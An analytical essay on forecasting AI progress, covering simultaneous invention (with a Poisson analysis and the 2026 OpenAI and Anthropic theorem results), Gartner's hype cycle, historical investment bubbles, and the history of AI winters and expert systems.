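Even if electricity is limited, the amount of work AI does could grow much faster than its electricity use, because each task can come to need less electricity. Suppose engineers halve the electricity that a given task takes every year. After five years, each unit of electricity would do 32 times as much work, so data centres with twice the electricity could do 64 times as many of these tasks. The real figure could be far lower, because the IEA also notes that newer abilities can lead to uses that take much more energy.

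Electricity supply is still one of the few things that would slow a laboratory using AI to do its own research. Its experiments would need electricity and chips that it could otherwise use to serve paying customers, and getting more of either would depend on factories, power stations and utilities outside its control.

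## Inventions made by several people at once

In a multiple discovery, two or more people or groups independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. The continuity argument relies on such cases as evidence that apparent breakthroughs are gradual. A shortage of electricity can hold up one AI laboratory, but it delays a discovery only if no other laboratory is about to make the same one.

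The economist Matt Clancy gives the standard examples in *How common is independent discovery?*. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each worked out calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone at nearly the same moment. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 such cases. According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, one of the "great questions" Ogburn had set himself was whether great men change the course of events independently of social forces. He and Thomas argued that any large population contains able people, so what matters is what their culture gives them to work with. They suggested that the steamboat was inevitable once people had boats and steam engines.

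The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961 with the hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. One explanation is that a scientist who reads that someone else has solved his problem usually stops working on it, and nobody records that he was close. Henry Cavendish is a useful case because he left much of his work unpublished, and other scientists later made many of his discoveries again without knowing of his work. Merton (1963) added that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed out multiples over the previous century and a half, apparently independently.

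### Who invented the light bulb

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Mark Lemley calls the story of the lone genius largely a myth. According to the abstract, surveys of hundreds of important technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. If so, the patent system gives a very large reward to inventors who were only slightly ahead of their rivals.

Lemley's best-known case is the light bulb. By the late 1870s inventors had been passing current through thin pieces of carbon for decades, and the mercury pump had recently made it possible to remove nearly all the air from a glass bulb, so the carbon did not burn up at once. Alexander Lodygin had made carbon lamps in Russia, Joseph Swan was showing them to audiences in the north of England, and William Sawyer and Albon Man were working on them in New York. Lemley, quoted in the patent blog post *If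 we can't agree on Edison's light bulb in 2017*, credits Thomas Edison with finding a species of bamboo that worked better than Sawyer and Man's carbonised paper, because it had a higher electrical resistance and so turned more of the power into light.

Lemley understates the importance of high resistance in Edison's lamp. A 100-watt lamp draws 1 ampere at 100 volts and 10 amperes at 10 volts. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the low-voltage lamp wastes 100 times as much power in the same wire, or needs 100 times as much copper to waste the same amount. A 100-watt lamp needs a high resistance to run at the higher voltage. Edison wanted to light a district from one power station, and he could not have afforded the cables for low-resistance lamps. He reached high resistance with carbonised thread in 1879, before he tried bamboo.

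A rebuttal of Lemley on the patent-law site IPWatchdog points out that he cites an 1895 Supreme Court case on the lamp without reporting the outcome. The court upheld a ruling that Sawyer and Man's patent was invalid. Their lamps also lasted only a few hours, whereas Edison's became a commercial product. The ruling is weaker evidence against the two men than the short lifetimes, because the court objected that they had claimed far more materials than they had tested, not that they had no lamp. Several people share the invention of the electric lamp, but Edison has a much better claim to the innovation, the first lamp that fitted into a system people would pay for. Without him, Swan would probably have sold a usable lamp within a few years.

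Anyone who counts simultaneous inventions has to decide whether the inventors made the same thing. The light bulb had at least four inventors if the term means glowing carbon in a vacuum, but there may have been only one if it means a durable, high-resistance lamp for a public electricity supply. People who compile lists of simultaneous inventions have usually chosen the looser description, which gives a higher count.

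### Ripe parts or many hands

There are two main explanations for why several people make the same invention at once. The first, ripeness, is that an invention becomes possible when its parts are ready, and almost any competent person who works on it then succeeds. The second, chance, is that each attempt is unlikely to succeed, but so many people are trying that two of them sometimes succeed at the same time.

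The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton separated the two by counting how many people made each discovery. Let m be the average number of people who make a given discovery, which is the number trying multiplied by each one's chance of success. If each chance is small and the attempts are independent, the share of discoveries made by exactly k people follows the Poisson distribution, m^k × e^(−m) ÷ k!. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had earlier illustrated it with a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples. Here m is 1, so the share of apples that exactly two men grab is e^(−1) ÷ 2, or about 184 in a thousand.

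The table compares two such calculations with a collection of 264 multiples that Merton and Elinor Barber studied. The last column sets m to 5, which might be its value if most inventions were so ripe that several people usually succeeded.

| People making the same discovery | Merton and Barber's cases | Expected per 1,000, m = 1 | Expected per 1,000, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no record | 368 | 7 |
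| 1 | not counted | 368 | 34 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 84 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 140 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 175 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 175 |
| 6 or more | 11 | under 1 | 384 |

If most inventions were that ripe, about twice as many would be made independently by five people as by two. In the real list, inventions made by two people outnumber those made by three by more than three to one, as expected if success is rare and partly a matter of luck. The chance model also implies that more discoveries are made once (368) than several times (264). Merton's hypothesis is consistent with this only in its weaker form, that somebody else would eventually have made the discoveries that were made only once.

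In his book on creativity in science, Simonton argues that chance matters most in discovery, while logic, genius and the spirit of the age help or limit it. This is a sensible compromise, since people cannot make a discovery before the earlier work it depends on exists. But the first two rows of the table, for discoveries made by nobody and by one person, are guesses. Nobody can list the discoveries that people failed to make, and the compilers were not looking for discoveries made once. Simonton ran six computer simulations, some of which allowed researchers to hear of one another's successes and failures. All six gave the same pattern of discoveries made by two or three people, but they gave different numbers for discoveries that everyone missed.

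The bottom row also fits poorly, with 11 cases where we would expect fewer than one by chance. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched over 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier paper, meaning roughly that later authors cited the new work and stopped citing the old. They also found many more large groups of rivals than the Poisson model predicts, which they read as support for Merton's view that discoveries come from their historical context. The method doesn't rely on famous anecdotes, but it has the light bulb's problem on a larger scale, because two papers can make the same old paper obsolete by discovering different things. Still, we would expect a long tail of large groups if a few problems are ready for many people to solve while most remain long shots.

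Some inventions had no rival for years. Chester Carlson made his first dry photocopy in 1938, and more than twenty companies turned him down. Nobody beat him to it before the first successful office copier went on sale in 1959. Even when several people did make the same discovery independently, they could be decades apart, and some lists still count such cases as happening "at about the same time". Cavendish had found the relation between voltage and current by 1781, but it is named after Georg Ohm, who published it in 1827.

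### Two laboratories and the same theorems

Twice in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the same mathematical result at almost the same time. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon had expected machines to do this kind of work within ten years.

The first result concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false switches to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the hypothesis (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), within a day.

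The second was VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the permanent, a sum built from a square table of numbers. The conjecture is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any power of the table's size. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November. OpenAI released its own about four hours later, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report from the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

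Release dates don't always show when discoveries were made. According to a statement in Anthropic's paper, an internal Claude model found the core 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October with no human input, ten days before either company published. The paper describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. The papers appeared together partly because the companies chose to release them then, and the discoveries may have been further apart than the releases.

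The proofs themselves are better evidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought on a first reading that the two VP ≠ VNP proofs used similar techniques. Both compress a computation and then apply diagonalisation, an old way of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. But according to the Chinese report, some key steps differ, and Anthropic proved a slightly stronger bound on the number of operations, which OpenAI could have matched if it had copied Anthropic's paper that afternoon. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm counts all the settings that work, which is harder than finding out whether there is one, and Anthropic's does the same. Neither company needed to count them to refute the hypothesis, so their models probably took related approaches.

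Inventors may not be working independently even if they don't copy each other. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of how it solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. This was one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of them. OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of these problems, and on 1 September they set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. They announced a proof a week later, after using about 10,000 agents and spending millions of dollars. A rumour can be useful even if it contains no mathematics, because a rival can learn from it that the present tools are good enough. Galileo, for example, built his first telescope in 1609 after hearing that a Dutchman had made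 one.

There were rumours about other results too. In late November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he had to take new rumours about the laboratories' work seriously because so many earlier ones had proved correct. None of this shows that a rumour led to either of the paired results, but it makes it unlikely that the two were reached in complete isolation.

The two companies also had much the same starting point. Their models learned from the same published mathematics by broadly similar methods, and famous open problems were obvious targets for both. A smaller case from 2026 is more extreme. The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* describes how Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted papers on the same question three hours apart. They worked separately and took different approaches,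 but they used the same AI model, so their successes had a common cause. OpenAI's and Anthropic's work seems to have been more independent than this, but less independent than Newton's and Leibniz's. Each company probably found its own proofs, but they should not count as two unrelated attempts in a model like Simonton's.

### What rivals imply for forecasts

If rivals are close behind, stopping one of them achieves little. Suppose five laboratories are trying to build the same system. Each would need ten years on average if it worked alone, and their chances of success are independent and constant over time. The first success then comes after two years on average. If one laboratory gives up, the average wait rises to two and a half years, a delay of six months. If four give up, the wait is ten years, and if all five do, nobody builds the system. The history of simultaneous invention is therefore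 an argument against abstaining alone, but it doesn't show that an agreement covering most of the laboratories would fail.

Whether such an agreement could hold depends on what the discovery requires. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, a collection of his autumn blog posts, dismisses the idea that people should refrain from solving open problems with AI, partly because nobody could enforce it once anyone with a subscription had the same abilities. That argument is persuasive for theorems, but training the most powerful models takes large numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to hide than a proof.

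Secrecy similarly delays the spread of a discovery only until someone else makes it. Ohm found the same law 46 years after Cavendish, when there were few physicists, while the two AI companies were never far apart that autumn. A laboratory that kept a method secret in 2026 could expect a short lead, and a shorter one if others learned that the method existed.

Precursors give some warning of an invention. In 1878 a well-informed engineer could have named most of the parts of a successful lamp, and gas company shares fell that autumn when Edison announced, a year too early, that he had solved the problem. Mathematicians got a similar warning on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 results at once. By the end of that day they knew that other famous problems might be solved soon, but not which ones or when. After VP ≠ VNP was proved, Aaronson said he had no idea whether a proof of the far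 more famous P ≠ NP would come the next day or in a year.

The continuity argument wrongly treats simultaneous invention as a sign of gradual progress. Several inventors can approach the same invention by small steps over decades, as they did with the lamp, but they can also reach it together suddenly if they all receive the same powerful new tool in the same year. Having more rivals also shortens the wait for an invention, as in the example of the five laboratories. To find out whether a technology has advanced faster than its earlier trend, we need measurements of its performance, which a list of co-inventors does not provide.

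Gradual work could also end abruptly. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked since about 2009 towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's proof was among the 372 results, and she spent the following weeks working out how the proof worked.

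## Hype cycles and investment bubbles

The best-known model of how people react to new technologies is the hype cycle, which the American technology consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995 and still publishes new charts of every year. In this model, expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse, and then recover to a realistic level. Writers on AI often treat this pattern as a law of history. Doing so lets an optimist accept the continuity argument's claim that promises have repeatedly failed, and still see each failure as a stage on the way to success.

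### How Gartner draws the curve

Two of the firm's analysts, Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe five stages:

| Stage | What happens | Share of likely users who have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, usually before there is a product | none |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups multiply, and the faults of the first products begin to show | almost none |
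| Trough of disillusionment | Trials fail publicly, and many suppliers merge or close | under 5% |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better products appear, and firms learn where they are useful | under 5%, rising to about 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Ordinary firms start buying | about 30% and rising |

The horizontal axis represents maturity. The vertical axis represented visibility in 2003, but it represents expectations in Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024). Visibility and expectations can move in opposite directions, since a scandal makes a technology more visible but lowers what people expect of it.

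Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle by consensus rather than by formula. They go mainly by the amount of hype in the early stages and mainly by maturity in the later ones, so the two ends of the curve measure different things. They also consider media coverage, clients' enquiries and stock market activity, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. A fall in AI shares could therefore help move AI down the chart, and an investor who took the new position as independent evidence of a decline would be counting the same news twice.

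The model is also vague about timing. Linden and Fenn allowed five to eight years for a normal technology and one or two decades for a slow one. Gartner now says that three to five years is common, while its analyst Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years. Those ranges are too wide for investors to use in deciding when to buy back into a technology in the trough.

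Linden and Fenn thought most technologies would go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, because people stay the same even when the technology changes. But they listed many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies work but never attract enough users. Some technologies become obsolete before they reach the plateau. "Phoenix" technologies, which in their account included AI and intelligent agents, swing repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. With so many exceptions, almost any history is compatible with the hype cycle.

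### What happened to the technologies on the charts

Researchers have found waves of hype. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. Expectations of all three biofuels studied showed signs of a hype cycle. But Shi and Herniman complain that most academic work only confirms that such waves exist, without explaining how they rise and fall or how they relate to later adoption.

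Evidence for Gartner's particular curve is weaker. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy technologies through the firm's reports for 2003 to 2009. They compared the charts for tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of burning coal with counts of news articles and internet searches. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to use a mathematical model to place technologies on the curve. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own records and also found inconsistencies. They suggested that researchers look for peaks and disappointments within ordinary adoption curves, which would keep the idea of hype without Gartner's five stages.

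*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as showing that most of them pass through all five stages of the hype cycle. But that study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen, 2020), ranks technologies using Gartner's own placements from 2008 to 2017, so it cannot test whether those placements were right.

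In Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies. Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved through the whole hype cycle roughly as the model predicts. More than 50 had appeared for only one year. Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle and that biased memories make us think it does, a passage quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*.

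The Economist reached a similar conclusion in August 2024, estimating that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. If 100 technologies crash and 40 recover, people twenty years later will remember the early disappointments of the 40 they use, forget the other 60, and conclude that disappointment comes before success. This survivorship bias matters most to someone who owns shares in a technology that has just crashed. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, notes that promoters of Bitcoin and blockchain regularly cite the hype cycle as proof that a slump is temporary.

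Generative AI fits Gartner's hype cycle badly. According to 404 Media, Gartner announced in June 2024 that the technology had passed the peak of inflated expectations. By August a third of American workers were using it for their jobs, roughly the level of adoption that Linden and Fenn associate with the plateau. Gartner could reply that its clients are companies, far fewer of which had adopted generative AI, or that this is one of the rare technologies that people adopt before the hype peaks. In the June report, Gartner also moved cloud AI services backwards, from the slope to the trough, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud AI Services Slide Back to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024).

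### Ability, timing and price

People use "hype" to describe claims about what a technology will be able to do, claims about how soon it will do it, and the share prices of companies that sell it. Any of these can be inflated while the others are not.

The internet retailer Pets.com sold shares to the public in February 2000 and closed that November. Its investors correctly believed that people would buy dog food online, and in 2018 another company, Chewy, sold more than $3 billion worth of pet supplies that way. But the Pets.com investors were wrong about when this would happen and which company would profit. Similarly, Carlsson, an industry analyst, told Fortune (2024) that generative AI was a success by anyone's measure, but expectations of how quickly it would raise large companies' profits had been unrealistic.

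Share prices can crash just because investors decide that profits will arrive later than they had expected. Suppose that investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, and that a company will earn £1 billion a year for ever, starting in five years. Its shares are worth about £6.2 billion today. If investors learn that the same profits will start in fifteen years, the shares are worth about £2.4 billion, a fall of more than 60 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind about what the technology will eventually do.

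### British railways in the 1840s

Between 1844 and 1847 the British Parliament authorised around 9,000 miles of new railway, when the country had little more than 2,000. Companies built only about two thirds of it. Spending on railway construction reached about 7 per cent of national income in 1847. Railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, and by 1850 they had lost about two thirds of their peak value.

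Railway companies let investors buy shares in instalments, which made the swings larger. A buyer might pay a £5 deposit on a £50 share and owe the other £45 as building went on. If investors decided the line was worth 10 per cent more than it cost, his £5 stake became worth £10. If they decided it was worth 10 per cent less, his stake was worth nothing, and he still owed £45. Small changes of opinion about railways could therefore ruin people. Many had to sell in a hurry when companies demanded the rest of the money and interest rates rose.

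Britain's railway network more than doubled, to about 6,000 miles, even as railway shares were falling. Passengers made about 70 million journeys in 1850 and more than 300 million in 1870, so the crash was a poor guide to the future of steam railways. Investors had still wasted a great deal of money. The economic historian Mark Casson has estimated that a better-planned network of about 13,000 miles could have served Britain in 1914 as well as the 20,000 miles it had.

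### The dot-com crash

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not return to its peak until 2015. Telecommunications companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that did not arrive in time, and only a few per cent of the long-distance fibre in the United States was in use by 2002. WorldCom, one of the largest of these companies, went bankrupt that year with 107 billion dollars in assets, a record at the time.

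Internet use kept rising after the dot-com crash. About half of American adults were online in 2000 and about three quarters in 2010. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 per cent, but the company kept growing. The unused fibre-optic cable was still in the ground when online video needed it a few years later.

Some companies whose shares crashed in those years did not recover. Shares in Ballard Power, a Canadian maker of fuel cells for cars, also peaked in 2000 and lost more than 95 per cent of their value over the next decade. Fuel-cell cars are still rare. In 2002 an investor could have learned little from the share prices of Amazon and Ballard about which technology would spread. The number of customers, and what they were willing to pay, would have been a much better guide.

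### Why a crash can come before wide use

The economist Carlota Perez, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), argues that a bubble and a crash normally come before a major technology spreads through the economy. She identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting about half a century, and divides each into two periods. In the installation period, financiers looking for high returns back many rival firms and pay for more infrastructure than present demand justifies. Share prices rise out of proportion to profits, then collapse. At the turning point that follows, governments write new rules and investors become more cautious. In the deployment period, established producers then spread the technology through the rest of the economy.

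The crash helps because new owners can buy the infrastructure cheaply. A cable that cost 1 billion dollars must earn 100 million a year to give its builders a 10 per cent return. An owner who buys it out of bankruptcy for 50 million needs only 5 million a year for the same return, and can charge prices low enough to make new kinds of business possible. Global Crossing, another network company, went bankrupt in 2002 with more than 20 billion dollars in assets. The next year a Singaporean company bought 61.5 per cent of it for 250 million.

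Perez's scheme shares a weakness with the hype cycle, because it is based on technologies that succeeded. It also rests on only five cases, and their crashes had other causes as well. The period since 2000 fits the scheme poorly, since American productivity growth slowed within a few years of the dot-com crash and a worse financial crisis followed in 2008. Perez has argued that the two crashes belong to a single, unusually long turning point. That may be true, but an investor could not have learned it from her scheme in 2002. Her account is more persuasive as an explanation of how a crash can help a technology spread than as a way to predict when that will happen.

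### The AI boom

In August 2025 Sam Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. These opinions are compatible because one is about prices and the other is about what the technology can do.

In January and February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors they planned to spend a total of about 500 billion dollars on buildings and equipment that year, much of it for AI. That is about 1.6 per cent of American output, and the true share for AI is higher because many other companies are building too. By comparison, spending on railways was 7 per cent of British income in 1847.

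OpenAI's position in late 2025 shows how much depends on how quickly revenue grows. Altman said that November that the company had commitments of about 1.4 trillion dollars over eight years, and that he expected its revenue to reach an annual rate of more than 20 billion by the end of the year. Spread evenly, the commitments came to 175 billion a year. Revenue would reach that level in a little over three years if it doubled every year, but would take more than six if it grew by 40 per cent a year. Even 40 per cent growth, which would be excellent in almost any industry, could leave a company unable to meet such commitments.

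AI shares could crash even while the models kept improving and people used them more. The cause could be slower sales than lenders had counted on, higher interest rates, or competition between companies offering similar models. Competition would lower prices, which would hurt shareholders but benefit everyone else. Evidence that AI had reached its limits would have to come from the models themselves, for example if much larger training runs stopped producing better results.

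A crash could still slow AI down. Fortune (2025) notes that the past AI winters, when research funding fell sharply, all involved disillusionment among funders. Training and running powerful models costs far more now than research did then, so a laboratory that depended on new investment might have to stop this work. Perez's point that bubbles leave useful infrastructure behind is also less reassuring here than it was for railways and cables. Track and glass fibre last for decades, while a chip loses much of its value within several years as better ones appear. Buildings and grid connections would last longer, and a surviving company could buy them cheaply.

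AI companies' sales could keep rising because programmers and call centres find their products useful, but this would not confirm Altman's claim that AI will outdo the industrial revolution. Sales are also weaker evidence of demand when the supplier has helped to finance them than when the customer pays from its own profits. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, announced a plan to invest up to 100 billion dollars in OpenAI, one of the biggest users of its chips.

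AI agents could spread widely even if many agent projects fail. Gartner (2026) reported in October that 17 per cent of organisations had deployed AI agents and that more than 60 per cent expected to do so within two years. It also expected organisations to cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Both forecasts could come true, since a firm that starts five projects and cancels two still has three. Newspapers could then accurately report either that most companies used agents or that two in five agent projects had failed.

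## Seventy years of promises about machine intelligence

Many of the promises AI researchers have made about what machines will be able to do have failed. Histories of the field usually describe a series of booms, each ending in an AI winter. Historians of computing have recently revised this account, and forecasters can infer less from the revised version.

### Dartmouth and the thinking machine

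In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, proposed a summer research project on "artificial intelligence". He chose the name partly to avoid cybernetics, the established study of control in animals and machines. In the slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes McCarthy's later explanation that he did not want to accept Norbert Wiener, the leader of cybernetics, as a guru or have to argue with him. The proposal assumed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. About twenty people attended the project in 1956, most of them briefly.

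Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant Brains* (1949) had already counted every digital computer as a thinking machine. The Dartmouth group reserved the word "thinking" for abilities that people had and nobody yet knew how to program, such as learning and using language. Haigh's *Conjoined Twins* (2023) points out that the territory of AI therefore shrank whenever ordinary programming advanced. In 1968, for example, three AI researchers published A*, a route-finding method for a robot that had to cross a room. It became one of the standard methods, and hardly anyone now thinks that finding a route takes intelligence. Because people stop counting a problem as AI once programmers have solved it, lists of AI's successes are too short compared with lists of its failures.

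Two members of the Dartmouth group, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, arrived with a program called the Logic Theorist. It treated a proof as a path through a tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb to skip unpromising branches. Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. The program did well on theorems from a logic textbook, but its successor, the General Problem Solver, disappointed them on other kinds of problem.

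In a lecture of November 1957, Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the lecture. Simon's evidence included a computer that designed small electric motors, another that played draughts fairly well, and a third that composed music in the style of Palestrina. He admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

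### Two critical reports

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its sponsors. American agencies had paid for it largely because they wanted to read Russian. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, found the programs slower than human translators, less accurate and about twice as expensive, and American funding dried up. By Edgerton's test, which measures a technology against the best alternative, machine translation in 1966 had negative value.

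But the panel's findings were about the programs of the day, which relied on dictionaries and rules of grammar. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM got much better translations by using large collections of text to calculate which words were likely to go together. Neural networks later improved on that. Anyone who took the 1966 findings as proof that machines would never translate well was wrong, but that took decades to become clear.

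In 1971, Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI, and his report became the most famous attack on the field. Lighthill (1972) promised only to describe how AI looked to a lay person who had spent two months reading its literature. He sorted the research into industrial automation, computer studies of the brain, and work meant to join the two, mainly by building general-purpose robots. He saw value in the first two but little in the robots.

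Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him before he began his report. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so an ambitious science of machine intelligence was unlikely to appeal to him. Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh lost the most from the report. Years earlier, in a report for the same council, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his own map of AI from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

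These findings weaken the report as an independent verdict, but they do not refute its main technical argument, about what Lighthill called the combinatorial explosion. If a proof takes 20 steps and a program has 10 options at each step, there are 10^20 possible paths, and a computer that checks a million paths a second needs about three million years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps deeper in the same time. Lighthill was right that faster machines alone would not make this kind of search practical. But if a program has learned which two of the ten options are worth trying at each step, only about a million paths remain, and the slower computer can check them in a second. Systems that learn from huge numbers of examples can now supply much of this judgment, which nobody in 1973 knew how to write down as rules.

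The council's advisers changed their minds within a decade. In 1982 two of them recommended a significant upgrade of AI staff and facilities at Edinburgh. One of the two had endorsed Lighthill's conclusions nine years earlier. Lighthill did not change his mind, and a 1986 magazine interview with him carried the headline "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast".

### The winter that may not have happened

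Many accounts date a first AI winter from Lighthill's report until about 1980. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, still does so when comparing past booms with the present one. Haigh's main evidence against this winter is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and then grew by 23 per cent a year through the supposedly worst years, reaching 3,500 by the middle of 1978. ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books more and more often through the 1970s. Growth in its use had stalled in the mid-1960s, which the usual history treats as a golden age.

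However, SIGART's membership measures interest in AI, not funding, and Haigh gives no figures for grants. He accepts that the best-known American laboratories may have suffered when Congress stopped the Defense Department's research agency from funding work with no direct military purpose. People from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their hardship may have been mistaken for the whole field's. SIGART's growth is also weak evidence about Britain, the country Lighthill was writing about. Computer science as a whole was expanding quickly too, and AI may have grown along with it. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 ten years later.

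Even with these limits, Haigh's figures make it hard to say that the whole field collapsed in the 1970s. Without a first winter, the supposed cycle of booms and winters has only one complete example, which is not enough to forecast when the next winter will come. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) objects to the metaphor for a different reason: winters come every year, so the word implies that another is due, but AI is a bundle of techniques, some of which keep improving when funding is short.

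### Expert systems

The winter that Haigh does accept followed a boom in expert systems in the 1980s. These programs stored specialists' knowledge as rules, for example that a patient with certain symptoms and a certain test result probably has a particular infection. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialist whenever the program made a mistake. Edward Feigenbaum, the method's chief promoter, said that a program with a few hundred good rules could match a professional's decisions.

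The standard success story was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into working configurations of its machines. It began with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than 40 million dollars a year. By 1985, according to Senator, businesses were investing roughly a billion dollars a year in expert systems. Governments also spent heavily, partly because they feared a Japanese programme to build intelligent computers. The American Strategic Computing Initiative, begun in 1983, promised self-driving vehicles.

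At a 1984 conference, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott described what might go wrong with AI within five years. Autonomous vehicles would not drive, AI start-ups would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to keep their funding. He called this scenario unlikely, but Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) reports that events followed it closely. The Defense Department's research agency gave up its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and by the end of the decade the market for expert systems was collapsing.

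Most buyers had hoped to save on scarce specialists, but had to hire even scarcer ones to maintain the rules. DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems in 1989. Even at a generous $200,000 each, they would have cost under $12 million a year, so DEC still came out well ahead if its claimed savings were accurate. Few companies had a task as well suited to fixed rules, or could afford such a team. Expert systems were also unreliable at the edges of their knowledge and could not learn. Senator adds that the tasks they took over were often a small part of a professional's work. A doctor spends little of the day on diagnosis, so even a program that diagnosed perfectly would have saved little time.

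Relational databases, which store records in linked tables, also began as a bold idea that many people doubted. Start-ups close to universities sold them to the same kinds of customer in the same years, and an investor in 1983 could not have told the two technologies apart by the excitement around them. But relational databases became standard in large companies, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

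Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024). In South Korea, though, AI funding and publications kept rising in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Rule-based programs also remained in use, as "business logic" in company software and as a feature of Oracle's databases.

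### One name for changing techniques

Haigh attributes AI's long run of disappointments and revivals to the use of "artificial intelligence" as a brand. Companies keep a brand name while they change the products sold under it, and researchers have done the same with AI. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the name mostly meant programs that followed rules written by people. Neural networks, which adjust themselves to fit examples, were so out of favour that Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences because no attempt had met with "any degree of success". Supporters of neural networks worked in psychology and engineering departments under names such as pattern recognition and machine learning. In the 1990s, Bell Labs' networks were reading handwritten cheques for banks. After neural networks began to win competitions in 2012, companies started calling them artificial intelligence.

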